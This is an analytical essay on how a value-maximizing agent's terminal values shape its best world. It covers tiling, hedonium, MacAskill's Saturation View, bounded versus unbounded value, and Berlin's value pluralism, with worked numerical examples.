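An agent that maximizes √joy + √discovery divides its matter 60 to 40. If it started with all joy, moving one unit of matter to discovery would lower √joy by less than 0.1 and raise √discovery by 1.4. It keeps moving matter until an extra unit would add about 0.11 to the total whether it went to joy or discovery. This agent's values are not separable, because the value a region's joy adds depends on how much joy there is elsewhere.

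The square roots have to apply to each good separately. An agent that maximizes √(joy + discovery) ranks worlds the same way as one that maximizes joy + discovery, so it also makes only joy. The roots must also apply to each good's total across the whole world. If the agent instead takes square roots within each region, and each region has one unit of matter, it splits the matter in every region 60 to 40 between joy and discovery. Value is then separable across regions again, so the agent tiles the universe with one mixed pattern.

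Even with square roots of the totals, there may be little variety. If the agent cares only about the amounts of joy and discovery, it will make all 180 units of joy and all 80 units of discovery using the most efficient pattern for each, so the universe will contain two patterns instead of one.

The division also depends on how much of each good a unit of matter yields. The split is 60 to 40 because the yields are 3 and 2. If better technology raised the yield of joy to 1,000 and left discovery at 2, the agent would put about 99.8 units of matter into joy and 0.2 into discovery. An agent with several values, each with diminishing returns, can therefore still create a world that is almost all joy.

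### The monoculture argument

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion without assuming separability. He compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, people differ widely in personality, interests, achievements and physical form, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

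To illustrate the argument, suppose a painter has a welfare of 8, a mathematician 9 and a gardener 10.

1. Raise the painter and the mathematician to 10 without otherwise changing what their lives are like. Two people are better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto the new world is better.
2. Replace the painter and the mathematician with copies of the gardener. There are still three lives at 10. Forethought's version of anonymity treats two worlds as equally good if they have the same number of lives at each level of welfare, so this change makes the world neither better nor worse.
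3. The world of three gardeners is therefore better than the original one.

The argument only requires the agent to rank the intermediate world, even if nobody could create it. Pareto and anonymity are consistent here because the number of people is finite.

Homogeneity has a higher total and a higher average than Variety, and it is more equal. Ranking worlds by their average shows that a ranking can favour uniformity without being separable, because how much a life adds then depends on how well off everyone else is. An agent that wanted the highest average would create only copies of the best life, but it would have no reason to create many of them, since one copy has the same average as a trillion. Uniformity leads to tiling only if more copies make the world better.

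The argument also holds the number of lives fixed, but an agent with a fixed stock of matter has to choose how many to create. It may prefer many copies of a life that needs fewer resources, since 100 lives worth 3 each have more total value than 25 lives worth 10 each. MacAskill takes this into account and concludes that, on almost all existing views, the best future consists almost entirely of whichever life gives the most value per unit of resource. He thinks people have never faced this choice in isolation, because past attempts to enforce uniformity also tended to make people worse off. Digital minds could change that if a civilization could find the most efficient design and copy it exactly.

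### Valuing variety for itself

Someone who values variety for its own sake can reject step 2. Replacing the painter and the mathematician makes the world less varied, so the new world can be worse even though everyone in it has a welfare of 10. The agent can keep a weaker form of anonymity, on which two worlds are equally good if they match in the kinds of lives as well as the levels of welfare. (MacAskill's Saturation View is one formal theory of this sort.)

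MacAskill gives several reasons to value variety. He imagines a moment more wonderful than anything anyone has yet experienced, and supposes that the same resources could produce another moment that is very slightly better. A maximizer would repeat the better moment almost endlessly and never create the first, which seems to him a tremendous loss. He also thinks that the original *David* was worth more than each replica, and that the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth.

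His other main argument starts from the claim that most people, if offered an extremely long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could be sure of never getting bored. MacAskill thinks this should carry some weight when we compare worlds, because utilitarians usually deny that the boundaries between people are morally fundamental. But someone who thinks those boundaries do matter can want variety within each life without wanting lives to differ from each other. If a billion people in different galaxies have the same rich and varied life, none of them experiences the repetition.

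One can also explain the preference for variety without valuing variety for its own sake. A varied society may learn more, and someone unsure what is valuable may want variety as a hedge. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that diversity is good because it is good for the people living in it. In a uniform world, the reader says, people would be bored and would never meet anyone different, unless they were deceived about almost everything. MacAskill accepts that variety often has these benefits but still finds Homogeneity worse when he sets them aside.

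The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection, based on Pareto. Suppose the same three people could either all live as gardeners with a welfare of 10, or live as a painter, a mathematician and a gardener with a welfare of 8, 9 and 10. Two of them would be worse off in the varied world and nobody would be better off, so anyone who values variety enough to prefer that world has to give up Pareto as well as anonymity.

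In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill answers that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world and need not benefit anyone. He points out that strict Pareto also rules out giving art, knowledge or the natural environment any value beyond what they do for people. *The Reified Referent* rejects this answer. It argues that a pattern that perhaps nobody ever experiences has no intrinsic moral value, and that claiming otherwise means imagining a fictional being who experiences it.

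Thornley's objection is serious for anyone who thinks that only people's welfare matters. It has less force against an agent that ranks universes by its own terminal values, since such an agent can value variety even if it benefits no one. MacAskill admits that some people don't share his intuition and think Homogeneity is the best possible future.

Tiling doesn't depend on exact copies either. Under the view the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *Unification*, two identical experiences are a single experience, so a second copy adds nothing. But MacAskill notes that an experience with a slightly different shade of colour in the background would count in full. The best world would then contain a huge number of nearly identical lives, with trivial details changed to keep them distinct. An agent that wants real variety therefore needs a measure of how similar two lives are.

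A universe can also become uniform without a maximizer planning it. MacAskill suggests that if many future beings each try to have the best life they can, they may all settle on the same one. Even if they all value variety, each may have little reason to give up the best life for a more varied world unless others do too.

### Patterns as large as a community

Some goods need more than one person. For example, a reader of MacAskill's post describes a view on which relationships improve a life only if the people in them differ. On that view, copies of one happy person would lack something valuable, so a maximizing agent would have to fill the universe with copies of whole communities. The reader finds this much less troubling than copies of one person, and doubts that many copies of an improved Earth would be obviously worse than a more varied universe.

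The derivation from separability allows patterns of this size. A region must be large enough to contain everything its value depends on, but it can then be copied like any other.

If value depends on the world as a whole, there may be no room for a second copy. For example, an agent whose utility is joy × discovery divides 100 units of matter equally between the two, as it did with 10, and reaches a utility of 15,000. Unlike the agent that adds square roots, it would divide the matter equally however little matter joy required.

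Now suppose that discovery adds to the value of joy only within the same community. Ten separate communities of 10 units each would each reach the earlier maximum of 150, for a total of 1,500. One community that uses all the matter is ten times as good. Because value grows faster than size, the pattern with the highest yield is a single community that takes up the whole universe.

### Hedonium

The best-known proposal for a tiled universe uses *hedonium*, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the term to Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which defines it as *computronium* (matter turned into highly efficient computing hardware) that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. *Dolorium* is the equivalent for pain. *Utilitronium* can refer more broadly to matter arranged to produce whatever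 a utilitarian thinks is valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

The case for hedonium starts from the view that "only pleasure has worth or value" (*Hedonism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If each unit of pleasure also counts equally wherever it occurs, the derivation of tiling applies. A forest, a city or a scientific institute then matters only for the pleasure it produces, and hedonium would produce more with the same energy.

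Shulman argues that if a civilization used a significant share of a galaxy's resources for hedonium or dolorium, human and animal life would make up a negligible part of a hedonist's total of pleasure and pain. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than goes into life on Earth, and only part of the energy that life uses powers nervous systems. Efficient computers could run the same experiences with less energy, and designers could remove everything that didn't contribute to pleasure.

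By default, Shulman expects the most efficient pleasure to be as intense per unit of energy as the most efficient pain. Injury may hurt more than sex feels good, but he attributes this to evolution, since a fatal injury reduces an animal's reproductive success more than a single sexual act increases it. A commenter replied that pain may be easier to produce because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman answered that artificial minds need not tie pain to damage as animals do. A hedonist's best world contains no dolorium, so the relative efficiency of pleasure and pain matters only for comparing worlds that contain both hedonium and dolorium. If 60 units of energy go to hedonium and 10 to dolorium, the balance is +50 if the two are equally efficient, but −40 if dolorium is ten times as efficient.

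Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind that lacked boredom might replay "a single highly optimized experience" until the end of time. Another might enjoy feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it could feel it had helped a friend when it had helped no one. Hedonium has both faults by these standards, because it repeats one experience and its pleasure need not be about anything. He also considers a mind that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious and so can't enjoy them, though he is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

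Yudkowsky doesn't think all repetition is bad. Elsewhere he suggests that nobody should want to be bored with breathing or with the basic activity of thinking, and that people should look for novelty at the levels in between. On this view, a universe that varied only in trivial details would still be repetitive, like a video game that changed only the colour of a few pixels.

Hedonists can reply that hedonium seems dull only because we imagine watching it from outside or getting tired of it. By definition, nothing in hedonium is bored. But this does not answer Yudkowsky's complaint about discovery, because someone may want to discover things, not just feel the pleasure of discovery. According to LessWrong's entry on hedonium, some people would welcome a universe tiled with it, while others take its undesirability as evidence that their terminal values don't all reduce to happiness.

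If each agent judges by its own values, hedonium can be the best universe for one and close to worthless for another without either being mistaken. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a powerful mind would notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. But an agent that doesn't want hedonium still has to work out what to want instead. Pummer (2017) points out that most pluralists agree with hedonists that pleasure is good for people, and disagree only about whether it is the only such good. A pluralist who just adds the value of pleasure to the value of other goods will still choose hedonium if pleasure takes little enough matter to produce, as the agent with 100 units of matter chose joy.

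### Potatium and rising costs

However, hedonists may not want the most intense pleasure everywhere. *The potatium shockwave* (Trammell 2019) considers self-replicating robots that spread through the universe producing pleasure. If each further improvement to an experience takes more resources than the last, the robots would create more total welfare by producing a mix of mediocre experiences than by perfecting each planet before moving on.

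Suppose it costs 1 unit of energy to reach a planet and *q*² units to produce *q* units of joy there. With 100 units of energy, the options include:

| Joy per planet | Energy per planet | Planets | Total joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 80 | 40 |

The best plan gives each planet 1 unit of joy. Trying for 3 units of joy uses 10 units of energy per planet, most of which would do more good elsewhere. Going below 1 unit of joy spends too much energy on travel.

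If only 10 planets are within reach, the best plan is instead to give each of them 3 units of joy, which uses all the energy and produces 30 units in total. Giving each of them 1 unit would produce only 10 and leave 80 units of energy unused. Trammell similarly argues that over a finite period, the best level of experience generally rises again, because spreading further brings diminishing returns.

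In the example with plenty of planets, every planet still gets the same experience, so convex costs change which pattern the agent copies but do not prevent tiling. Shulman defines hedonium as the most efficient source of pleasure, which is not necessarily the most intense, so the mediocre pattern could count as hedonium if the energy cost includes travel.

For a mixture of goods to be better than a single good, one of the goods has to take more matter per unit as the agent makes more of it. Suppose *m* units of matter produce 30√*m* units of joy, perhaps because some materials are much better for making joy and the agent uses those first. All 100 units still produce 300 units of joy. But using 56.25 units for joy and the rest for discovery produces 225 units of joy and 87.5 of discovery, for a total of 312.5. The agent then makes both goods, even though it only adds them together.

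### Tiling with and without a limit on value

Tiling doesn't require unbounded value. An agent with the bounded utility (*J* + *D*)/(*J* + *D* + 30) still puts all 100 units of matter into joy, because it ranks worlds in the same order as an agent that maximizes *J* + *D*. An agent with the utility √*J* + √*D*, which has no upper limit, divides its matter between the two goods. Tiling depends on whether the agent's ranking is separable, and a bounded utility function can represent a separable ranking.

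If the agent has unlimited matter, tiling does not give it a best world, because more matter always allows more joy. A larger universe with no joy can have a higher total value than a smaller one tiled with joy. For example, 151 units of matter used entirely for discovery give a total of 302, while 100 units used entirely for joy give 300. For any finite amount of matter, using all of it for joy is still best, so the agent knows to use each additional unit for joy.

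## Whether an upper limit on value restores an optimum

Without a limit on value or on matter, an agent may have no best world, and even with limited matter its best world may be one pattern repeated everywhere. A limit on value may solve both problems, depending on whether it applies to the total value of a world or to the value of each kind of good in it.

### A limit on the total

Let *S* be the total value of a world, such as joy + discovery, and let *V* = *S*/(*S* + 1), which is always below 1. Like the earlier bounded utility functions, *V* ranks worlds in the same order as *S*, so an agent that switches from *S* to *V* still has no best world if matter is unlimited and still tiles if matter is limited.

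The switch does create near-optimal worlds. A world with *S* = 99 has *V* = 0.99, so no possible world is more than 0.01 better. The choice between tiling and variety also matters less. With 100 units of matter, *V* is 0.9967 for all joy, 0.9960 for an even split and 0.9950 for all discovery. Tiling is still best, but the agent loses less than 0.002 by avoiding it, so even a slight additional preference for variety could change its choice.

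The agent cannot tell from the ranking of worlds how close a world is to the ceiling. The function *S*/(*S* + 1,000,000) produces the same ranking, but it gives a world with *S* = 99 a value of only about 0.0001. The two functions differ in which lotteries the agent would accept. If *V* = *S*/(*S* + *k*), a world with *S* = *k* is worth half the ceiling, so the agent would not trade it for a 50% chance of a better world and a 50% chance of nothing, however good the better world was.

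### A limit on each kind of good

Suppose the agent instead maximizes *J*/(*J* + 1) + *D*/(*D* + 1), where *J* is joy and *D* is discovery. Each good can now contribute at most 1. A world with 3 units of each is worth 1.5, so it now ranks above a world with any amount of joy and no discovery.

With 100 units of matter, the agent puts about 45 into joy and 55 into discovery, because discovery needs more matter to get close to its limit. If better technology raised the yield of joy from 3 units to 1,000 per unit of matter, the agent would put only about 4 units into joy and 96 into discovery. The agent that adds square roots would instead put 99.8 into joy. Both agents have diminishing returns, but for the agent with capped goods, a little matter now brings joy so close to its limit that more would add almost nothing.

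With unlimited matter there is still no best world, because value approaches 2 as joy and discovery both increase but never reaches it. A best world exists if the agent stops valuing additional units of each good past some amount. For example, if only the first 100 units of each good count, every world with at least 100 units of each is best. An agent that always wants more joy does not have such values.

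With two capped goods, the agent also has only two patterns to copy. For more variety, it needs many kinds of good and a way to tell when two experiences differ enough to count separately.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill developed the Saturation View with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and Forethought published a draft in April 2026. It applies a limit to each region of a landscape of possible experiences. (The theory can also use whole lives, but MacAskill prefers experiences.)

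Each experience has a *type*, which depends on what it is like, such as whether it is joyful or awed, visual or tactile, simple or complex. Similar types are close together in the landscape. How good the experience is, its *welfare*, is not part of its type. An experience adds *intensity* to its own place in the landscape and to places nearby, in proportion to its welfare. The *illumination* of a place rises with intensity, but more and more slowly, and it has an upper limit. Good and bad experiences have separate intensities, so the value of a world is

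*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*).

Here *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the good and bad intensities at place *s*, and φ turns intensity into illumination between 0 and 1. *C*(*s*) is the value of full illumination at *s*, and μ measures the size of regions. For value to have a limit, the integral of *C* over the whole landscape must be finite.

MacAskill illustrates the theory with nine types in a three-by-three grid. The central cell contains experiences that are barely good or barely bad, with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. Stronger experiences belong to the other eight cells. Each stronger experience adds its welfare in equal shares to its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. The weak experiences affect only the central cell. A cell with intensity *x* has illumination φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). The value of a world is the illumination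 from good experiences minus the illumination from bad ones, summed over the nine cells.

Suppose experiences of one corner type have a total welfare of 8, experiences of a type beside it have 6, and another corner type has −4:

1. The corner type reaches 4 cells and gives each an intensity of 2. The type beside it reaches 6 cells and gives each an intensity of 1.
2. The 4 cells that both reach have an intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75. The other 2 have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5. The good experiences are therefore worth 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.
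3. The bad experiences give 4 cells a bad intensity of 1 each, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world is worth 2.

A type in the middle of a side reaches 6 cells, so a world that contains only that type is always worth less than 6. For a corner type the limit is 4. A varied world can approach 9:

| Total welfare | All in one side type | Split equally among four side types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
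| 6 | 3.00 | 3.55 |
| 54 | 5.40 | 7.66 |
| 5,400 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

When there is little welfare, variety hardly matters and the value of a world is close to its total welfare. But with a lot of welfare, variety matters so much that 54 units spread over four types are better than any amount in a single type.

However, the model requires very little variety. Two types on opposite sides together reach all nine cells, so copies of only two experiences can also bring value as close to 9 as the agent likes. In the full theory, MacAskill wants each type to reach only a tiny part of the landscape, so that coming close to the upper limit requires trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

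The central cell is meant to block the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any utopia there is a better world containing only lives barely worth living. In the model, any number of barely good experiences light up only one cell and are together worth less than 1.

### Whether any world reaches the ceiling

Under the Saturation View, an agent with finite resources can have a best world, and it will usually be varied. If resources are unlimited but every world must be finite, no world is best, because each cell's illumination can always rise a little further.

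Infinite worlds may reach the upper limit. If infinitely many good experiences give a cell infinite intensity, the cell is fully illuminated in the simplest version of the theory. In the nine-cell model, a world with infinitely many good experiences of two opposite side types, and no bad ones, is then worth exactly 9. This makes it a best world, tied with many others. But adding another happy person would not improve it. There is a best world because the agent stops caring about more of the same goods, as when only the first 100 units of joy count.

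MacAskill leans towards a version that uses hyperreal numbers for intensity. In that version, each additional good experience improves even an infinitely happy world by an infinitely small amount, so there is again no best world.

Both versions can compare infinite worlds that count as equal by total welfare. Adding a few lives of very different types to a world with infinitely many copies of one life makes that world better by a finite amount. A world with infinite joy and infinite suffering has a definite value, because neither can contribute more than a finite amount. Moving planets with happy inhabitants closer together doesn't change a world's value. But the formal statement of the theory covers only worlds with finitely many experiences, so these results still need a full proof.

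### A ceiling or a logarithm

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why value should have an upper limit. A logarithm also rises more and more slowly, but it has no upper limit.

Suppose each cell in the model were worth the natural logarithm of 1 + *x*. A world with an intensity of 100 in all nine cells would be worth 41.5. A world of one type, with an intensity of 1,100 in six cells, would be worth 42.0. So enough copies of one experience would beat any finite varied world, and no world would be near-optimal. An agent with a fixed amount of welfare to distribute would still prefer variety, but large numbers could again outweigh variety. With *x*/(*x* + 1), which always stays below 1, the varied world is worth 8.9 and the other less than 6.

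MacAskill says that value has a limit because there is only so much landscape to light up. This explains why the number of regions an agent can light might be limited, but not why each region's brightness should be. His published replies to comments do not address this. The draft gives a more direct reason, the intuition that some varied world of excellent lives is better than any number of copies of a single life. A logarithm contradicts that intuition because it has no upper limit. The reader has a different intuition, that another happy person always makes the universe better, however many similar people there are, and an agent that shares it has no reason to accept a limit.

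An upper limit on value does help with gambles. Each of the devil's offers gives a slightly smaller chance of ten times as much happiness. An agent that holds the Saturation View has a reason to stop accepting them, because at some point the only way to provide ten times as much happiness is to add near-copies of experiences that are already abundant, which add little value on that view.

### Similar lives far away

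Under the Saturation View, the value of a new life depends on whether similar lives exist elsewhere. This seems strange if those lives are in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy and nobody can affect them.

MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety must accept some dependence of this kind. If two populations contribute value to entirely separate parts of the landscape, their values add. Even where they overlap, the first trillions of near-copies could count almost in full. For example, φ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*¹⁰)^(1/10) differs from *x* by only about one part in 10,000 when a region is halfway to its limit. He also thinks that if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, that would be a natural reason to create something new.

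These replies make the problem rarer but do not remove it. In the nine-cell model, a cell with an intensity of 9,999 has an illumination of 0.9999, so extra joy there can never add more than 0.0001. An intensity of 0.001 in a dark cell adds nearly ten times as much. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that, if enough people had already had a certain kind of perfect bliss, one person eating the first M&M ever could therefore matter more than infinitely many others having that bliss.

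Similar worries led MacAskill to apply the theory to experiences rather than whole lives. Applied to lives, it could favour helping people with unusual lives over helping people who are worse off but live like many others. Even when the theory is applied to experiences, inequality can be better than equality if it brings enough variety. In his replies to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill accepts this but points out that making someone richer or happier does not in itself add variety, because welfare is not part of an experience's type.

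One commenter on those replies raises a larger problem. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible type of experience may already occur infinitely often. In the simplest version of the theory, nothing anyone does would then make the universe better. MacAskill concedes in his draft that we may live in such a universe. The hyperreal version avoids this result by counting each improvement as an infinitely small gain. MacAskill adds that such small differences only break ties, so it matters less if some of them depend on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. But if every type of experience already occurs infinitely often, every choice would be such a tie.

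The dependence on distant lives is less of a problem for an agent choosing a complete world, because it chooses those lives too. The dependence matters most to an agent that controls only part of a universe and cannot see the rest.

### Worlds full of suffering

MacAskill considers three ways to count bad experiences:

- Suffering adds up without limit, and only good experiences saturate.
- Both saturate, and the worst possible world is as bad as the best is good.
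- Both saturate, but the worst possible world is worse than the best is good.

If suffering has no limit, no amount of good can compensate for the worst worlds. An agent that maximizes expected value would then give up an almost certain utopia, even for a world full of suffering, to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. This brings back the extreme gambles that the theory was supposed to prevent.

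If suffering saturates, adding more to a region that already contains enough of it hardly makes the world worse. The agent could then improve the world by adding any amount of familiar suffering along with one slightly good life of a new kind. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view.

MacAskill replies that any theory with a lower limit on value has a similar problem once the agent maximizes expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or full of suffering. The agent can do nothing, or accept a plan that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If the value of a universe full of suffering is close enough to the lower limit, the plan has higher expected value than doing nothing. MacAskill suggests making the lower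 limit enormous, so that such cases are extremely rare, but admits that the problem remains in principle.

Saturation would also make a variety of tortures worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill weakly shares this intuition, but says people who don't share it could treat all bad experiences as one type. A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong post points out that, under the original version, farm animals' suffering counts for less than many people assume if the animals suffer in similar ways. The third option also has a drawback, since some large and varied population of suffering lives would outweigh every possible good.

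*The Reified Referent* also warns people who care more about reducing suffering than increasing happiness that valuing variety could encourage a wider range of experiences, from very good to very bad, at the expense of tranquillity.

### Who draws the map

The Saturation View cannot be used to rank worlds until someone decides which experiences are similar, how large each region is and how much each can be worth. MacAskill says we should not assume that this structure describes anything independent of ethics. For now it is mathematics designed to produce "the axiology we want", meaning a plausible ranking of worlds.

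The treatment of barely good experiences shows how much depends on these decisions. If such experiences could be of any type, enough of them would cover the whole landscape and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. The view therefore confines them to a small region, which one LessWrong commenter on Forethought's replies finds contrived. MacAskill argues that our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is itself evidence that barely good experiences lack the kind of variety that matters. He also argues that certain experiences, such as creative insight, may never be barely good, whereas riding a bike can be. But a barely good life can still contain both great joy and great pain. If experiences are the basic units, enough lives of that sort can be better than a utopia, which MacAskill does not find repugnant.

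Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build technology, argues in *Optimization and its Discontents* that the whole approach is mistaken. It thinks variety is valuable because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, as John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty*. On this account, a theorist who maps the possible experiences in advance assumes knowledge that nobody has yet, so the map will only reflect the theorist's own intuitions.

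This is a serious objection to presenting one map as correct for everyone. It is a weaker objection to an agent ranking worlds by its own terminal values, since those values can determine which differences matter. But the agent's values would still need to be detailed enough to do this, and the agent may not know what experiences are possible until it has explored them.

Some arbitrariness may be unavoidable. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that theorems rule out any ranking of populations that satisfies all the principles in several attractive sets. Anyone who adopts a theory therefore has to choose which intuition to give up.

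### How much has to go right

In *No easy eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how common near-best futures are. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future worth more than 0.9 is near-best, and one worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great". They call a view of value *fussy* if mostly great futures are very unlikely, say less than 1%, when nobody seriously tries to bring about the best outcome. If such futures are common, the view is *easygoing*. Even if they are rare, an agent that can choose any feasible world can deliberately choose one of them.

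Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people at a time live on Earth or beyond, all free and wonderfully happy, with little animal suffering. If value is linear in resources, this future is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible one, though many people would expect it to come close. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal civilization filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

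Using all the galaxies is not enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best use of resources is probably far better than almost any other, so most resources must go to some very specific arrangement. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence about patterns that an advanced civilization might design. If many designs came within a few percent of the best, as 2.99 units of joy comes close to 3, linear value would still require vast resources, but there would be more good ways to use them.

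They also offer a model in which value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02, so a single serious flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. With five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48.

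### Limits that hardly change the choice

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that an upper limit on the value of the whole universe usually does not make an agent easier to satisfy, because we can affect so little of the universe that value is almost linear over the range we control.

Suppose the value of the universe is *S*/(*S* + 1,000), where *S* is 1,000,000 without us and we can add up to 100 to it. The universe is within 0.001 of the upper limit of 1 whatever we do, so every feasible world is near-optimal in that sense. But adding 50 gives almost exactly half the gain from adding 100, so we still need more than half our resources, used as well as possible, to achieve most of what we can.

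A view can instead limit the value of the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this can violate stochastic dominance with respect to the value of the universe as a whole. The limit also has to be low enough for humanity to approach it, because otherwise value is again almost linear over the range humanity can reach.

Even with a low limit, the result depends on how the view combines goods and bads. It can limit each separately and then subtract, or subtract first and limit the balance. If *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1) and the same amount of bad is worth −*x*/(*x* + 1), the two methods disagree about which of these worlds is better:

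| World | Separate limits | Limit on the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If goods and bads have separate limits, even a small amount of bad can greatly lower the total value. In *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit, and that goods and bads count symmetrically. If a civilization fills all 10²² stars in the affectable universe and puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use, it produces one star system's worth of bad, which is enough to get at least halfway to the lower limit. The total then cannot exceed half the achievable value, however much good the other systems produce. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

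Limiting the balance of good and bad gives an easygoing view, since a huge surplus of good can make up for a great deal of bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill find one implication implausible. If a million galaxies of bad exactly cancel a larger number of galaxies of good, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. If there is no lower limit, extinction may also be preferable on such a view, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one.

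An agent may also be unsure whether its values have a limit. Suppose it gives equal credence to one unbounded view and two bounded views. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view. The average is about 0.53, so the agent would prefer a 54% chance of the best future and a 46% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

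That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. From around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. An agent using this method would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight, just because there was more to gain. The methods they consider more plausible make the gap larger on the unbounded view. That view then has more influence on the agent's choice, so the combined view is fussy too.

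## How terminal values conflict, and what is left of the ranking

An agent that caps the value of each good still needs a rule for adding those values together before it can rank worlds. If its values conflict, it may have no such rule. How serious this is depends especially on whether unlimited matter, space and time would end the conflict.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Do unlimited resources end it? |
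|---|---|---|
| Resource conflict | Joy and discovery both use matter | Yes |
| Logical conflict | No suffering anywhere, and somebody comforting a person in pain | No |
| Opposition over one quantity | More conscious life is better by one value and worse by another | No |

### When more matter helps

Joy and discovery conflict only because they use the same matter. Any combination of the two is possible with enough matter, so an agent with unlimited matter never has to give up one to get the other.

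A large but finite stock of matter does not end the conflict if the agent always prefers more joy and more discovery, because the last unit of matter still has to go to one or the other. It can end the conflict if the agent counts only the first 100 units of each good. If each unit of matter yields either 3 units of joy or 2 of discovery, 84 units of matter are enough to reach both limits.

### When more matter does not help

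Nobody can comfort a person in pain unless somebody is in pain. So no world, however large, can contain real comfort of that kind without suffering.

Extra space helps if both values are local in scope. Suppose an agent wants there to be a society that lives in silence and a society that is never without music. One society cannot be both, but the agent can put two societies in different galaxies. "No suffering anywhere" is different because it applies to every region, so one person suffering in any galaxy violates it. "Silence everywhere" and "music everywhere" cannot both hold in any world that has a place where both apply.

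An agent can soften a universal value by treating it as a matter of degree. If it wants as little suffering as possible, one person having a headache and being comforted is only a small loss, but the agent still cannot have everything it wants.

### More of something against less of it

Suppose one of an agent's values favours as much conscious life as possible, while another favours an empty, undisturbed universe. Let *x* be the number of conscious beings, and let α and β, both positive, be the weights of the two values. The value of a world is then

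*V* = α*x* − β*x* = (α − β)*x*.

- If α is greater than β, every additional being makes the world better, so without a limit on *x* there is no best world.
- If α is less than β, the best world is the empty one, with *x* = 0.
- If α equals β, every world is equally good.

More resources do not reconcile these values. If physics allows at most *N* beings and α is greater than β, the best world has *N* beings, and raising *N* only moves that world further from an empty universe. Even a tiny difference between the weights determines which extreme is best. The agent fills the universe if α = 1.001 and β = 1, and leaves it empty if the weights are swapped.

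This all-or-nothing result depends on both values being linear in *x*. If additional life matters less and less, as in *V* = 20√*x* − *x*, the best world has 100 beings and a value of 100, while 81 or 121 beings would give only 99. This agent has a best world even with unlimited resources, because past 100 beings each additional one loses more on the second value than it gains on the first.

### Berlin on the perfect world

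The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–97) thought that some of the deepest human values conflict by their nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he defined his view, *value pluralism*, by contrast with *monism*. Monists hold that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin denied all three claims. He thought that liberty can conflict with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even if nobody misunderstands them.

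In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin calls a perfect whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent", not just unattainable. In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait*, Berlin (1996) lists goodness, truth, justice, liberty, self-realization, equality, mercy and beauty. He says that if ultimate values are incompatible, a world that combines them all "cannot be conceived, let alone exist".

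Part of Berlin's case rests on experience. *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, a reprint of his 1958 lecture, argues that without a prior guarantee that values harmonize, we have to rely on observation, which gives us no reason to suppose that all good things are reconcilable. But people have only observed values under scarcity, where a conflict over resources can easily be mistaken for a logical one. For example, Berlin says that liberty may have to be curtailed to feed the hungry and shelter the homeless, but enough food and housing would end that conflict. His example of mercy and justice is harder to resolve, because no amount of resources would let a judge both impose a sentence and waive it.

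Berlin sometimes qualified the claim. *The One and the Many*, in First Things, quotes him calling a perfect society incoherent "at any rate in terrestrial terms", but adds that he usually wrote as if the same were true of heaven.

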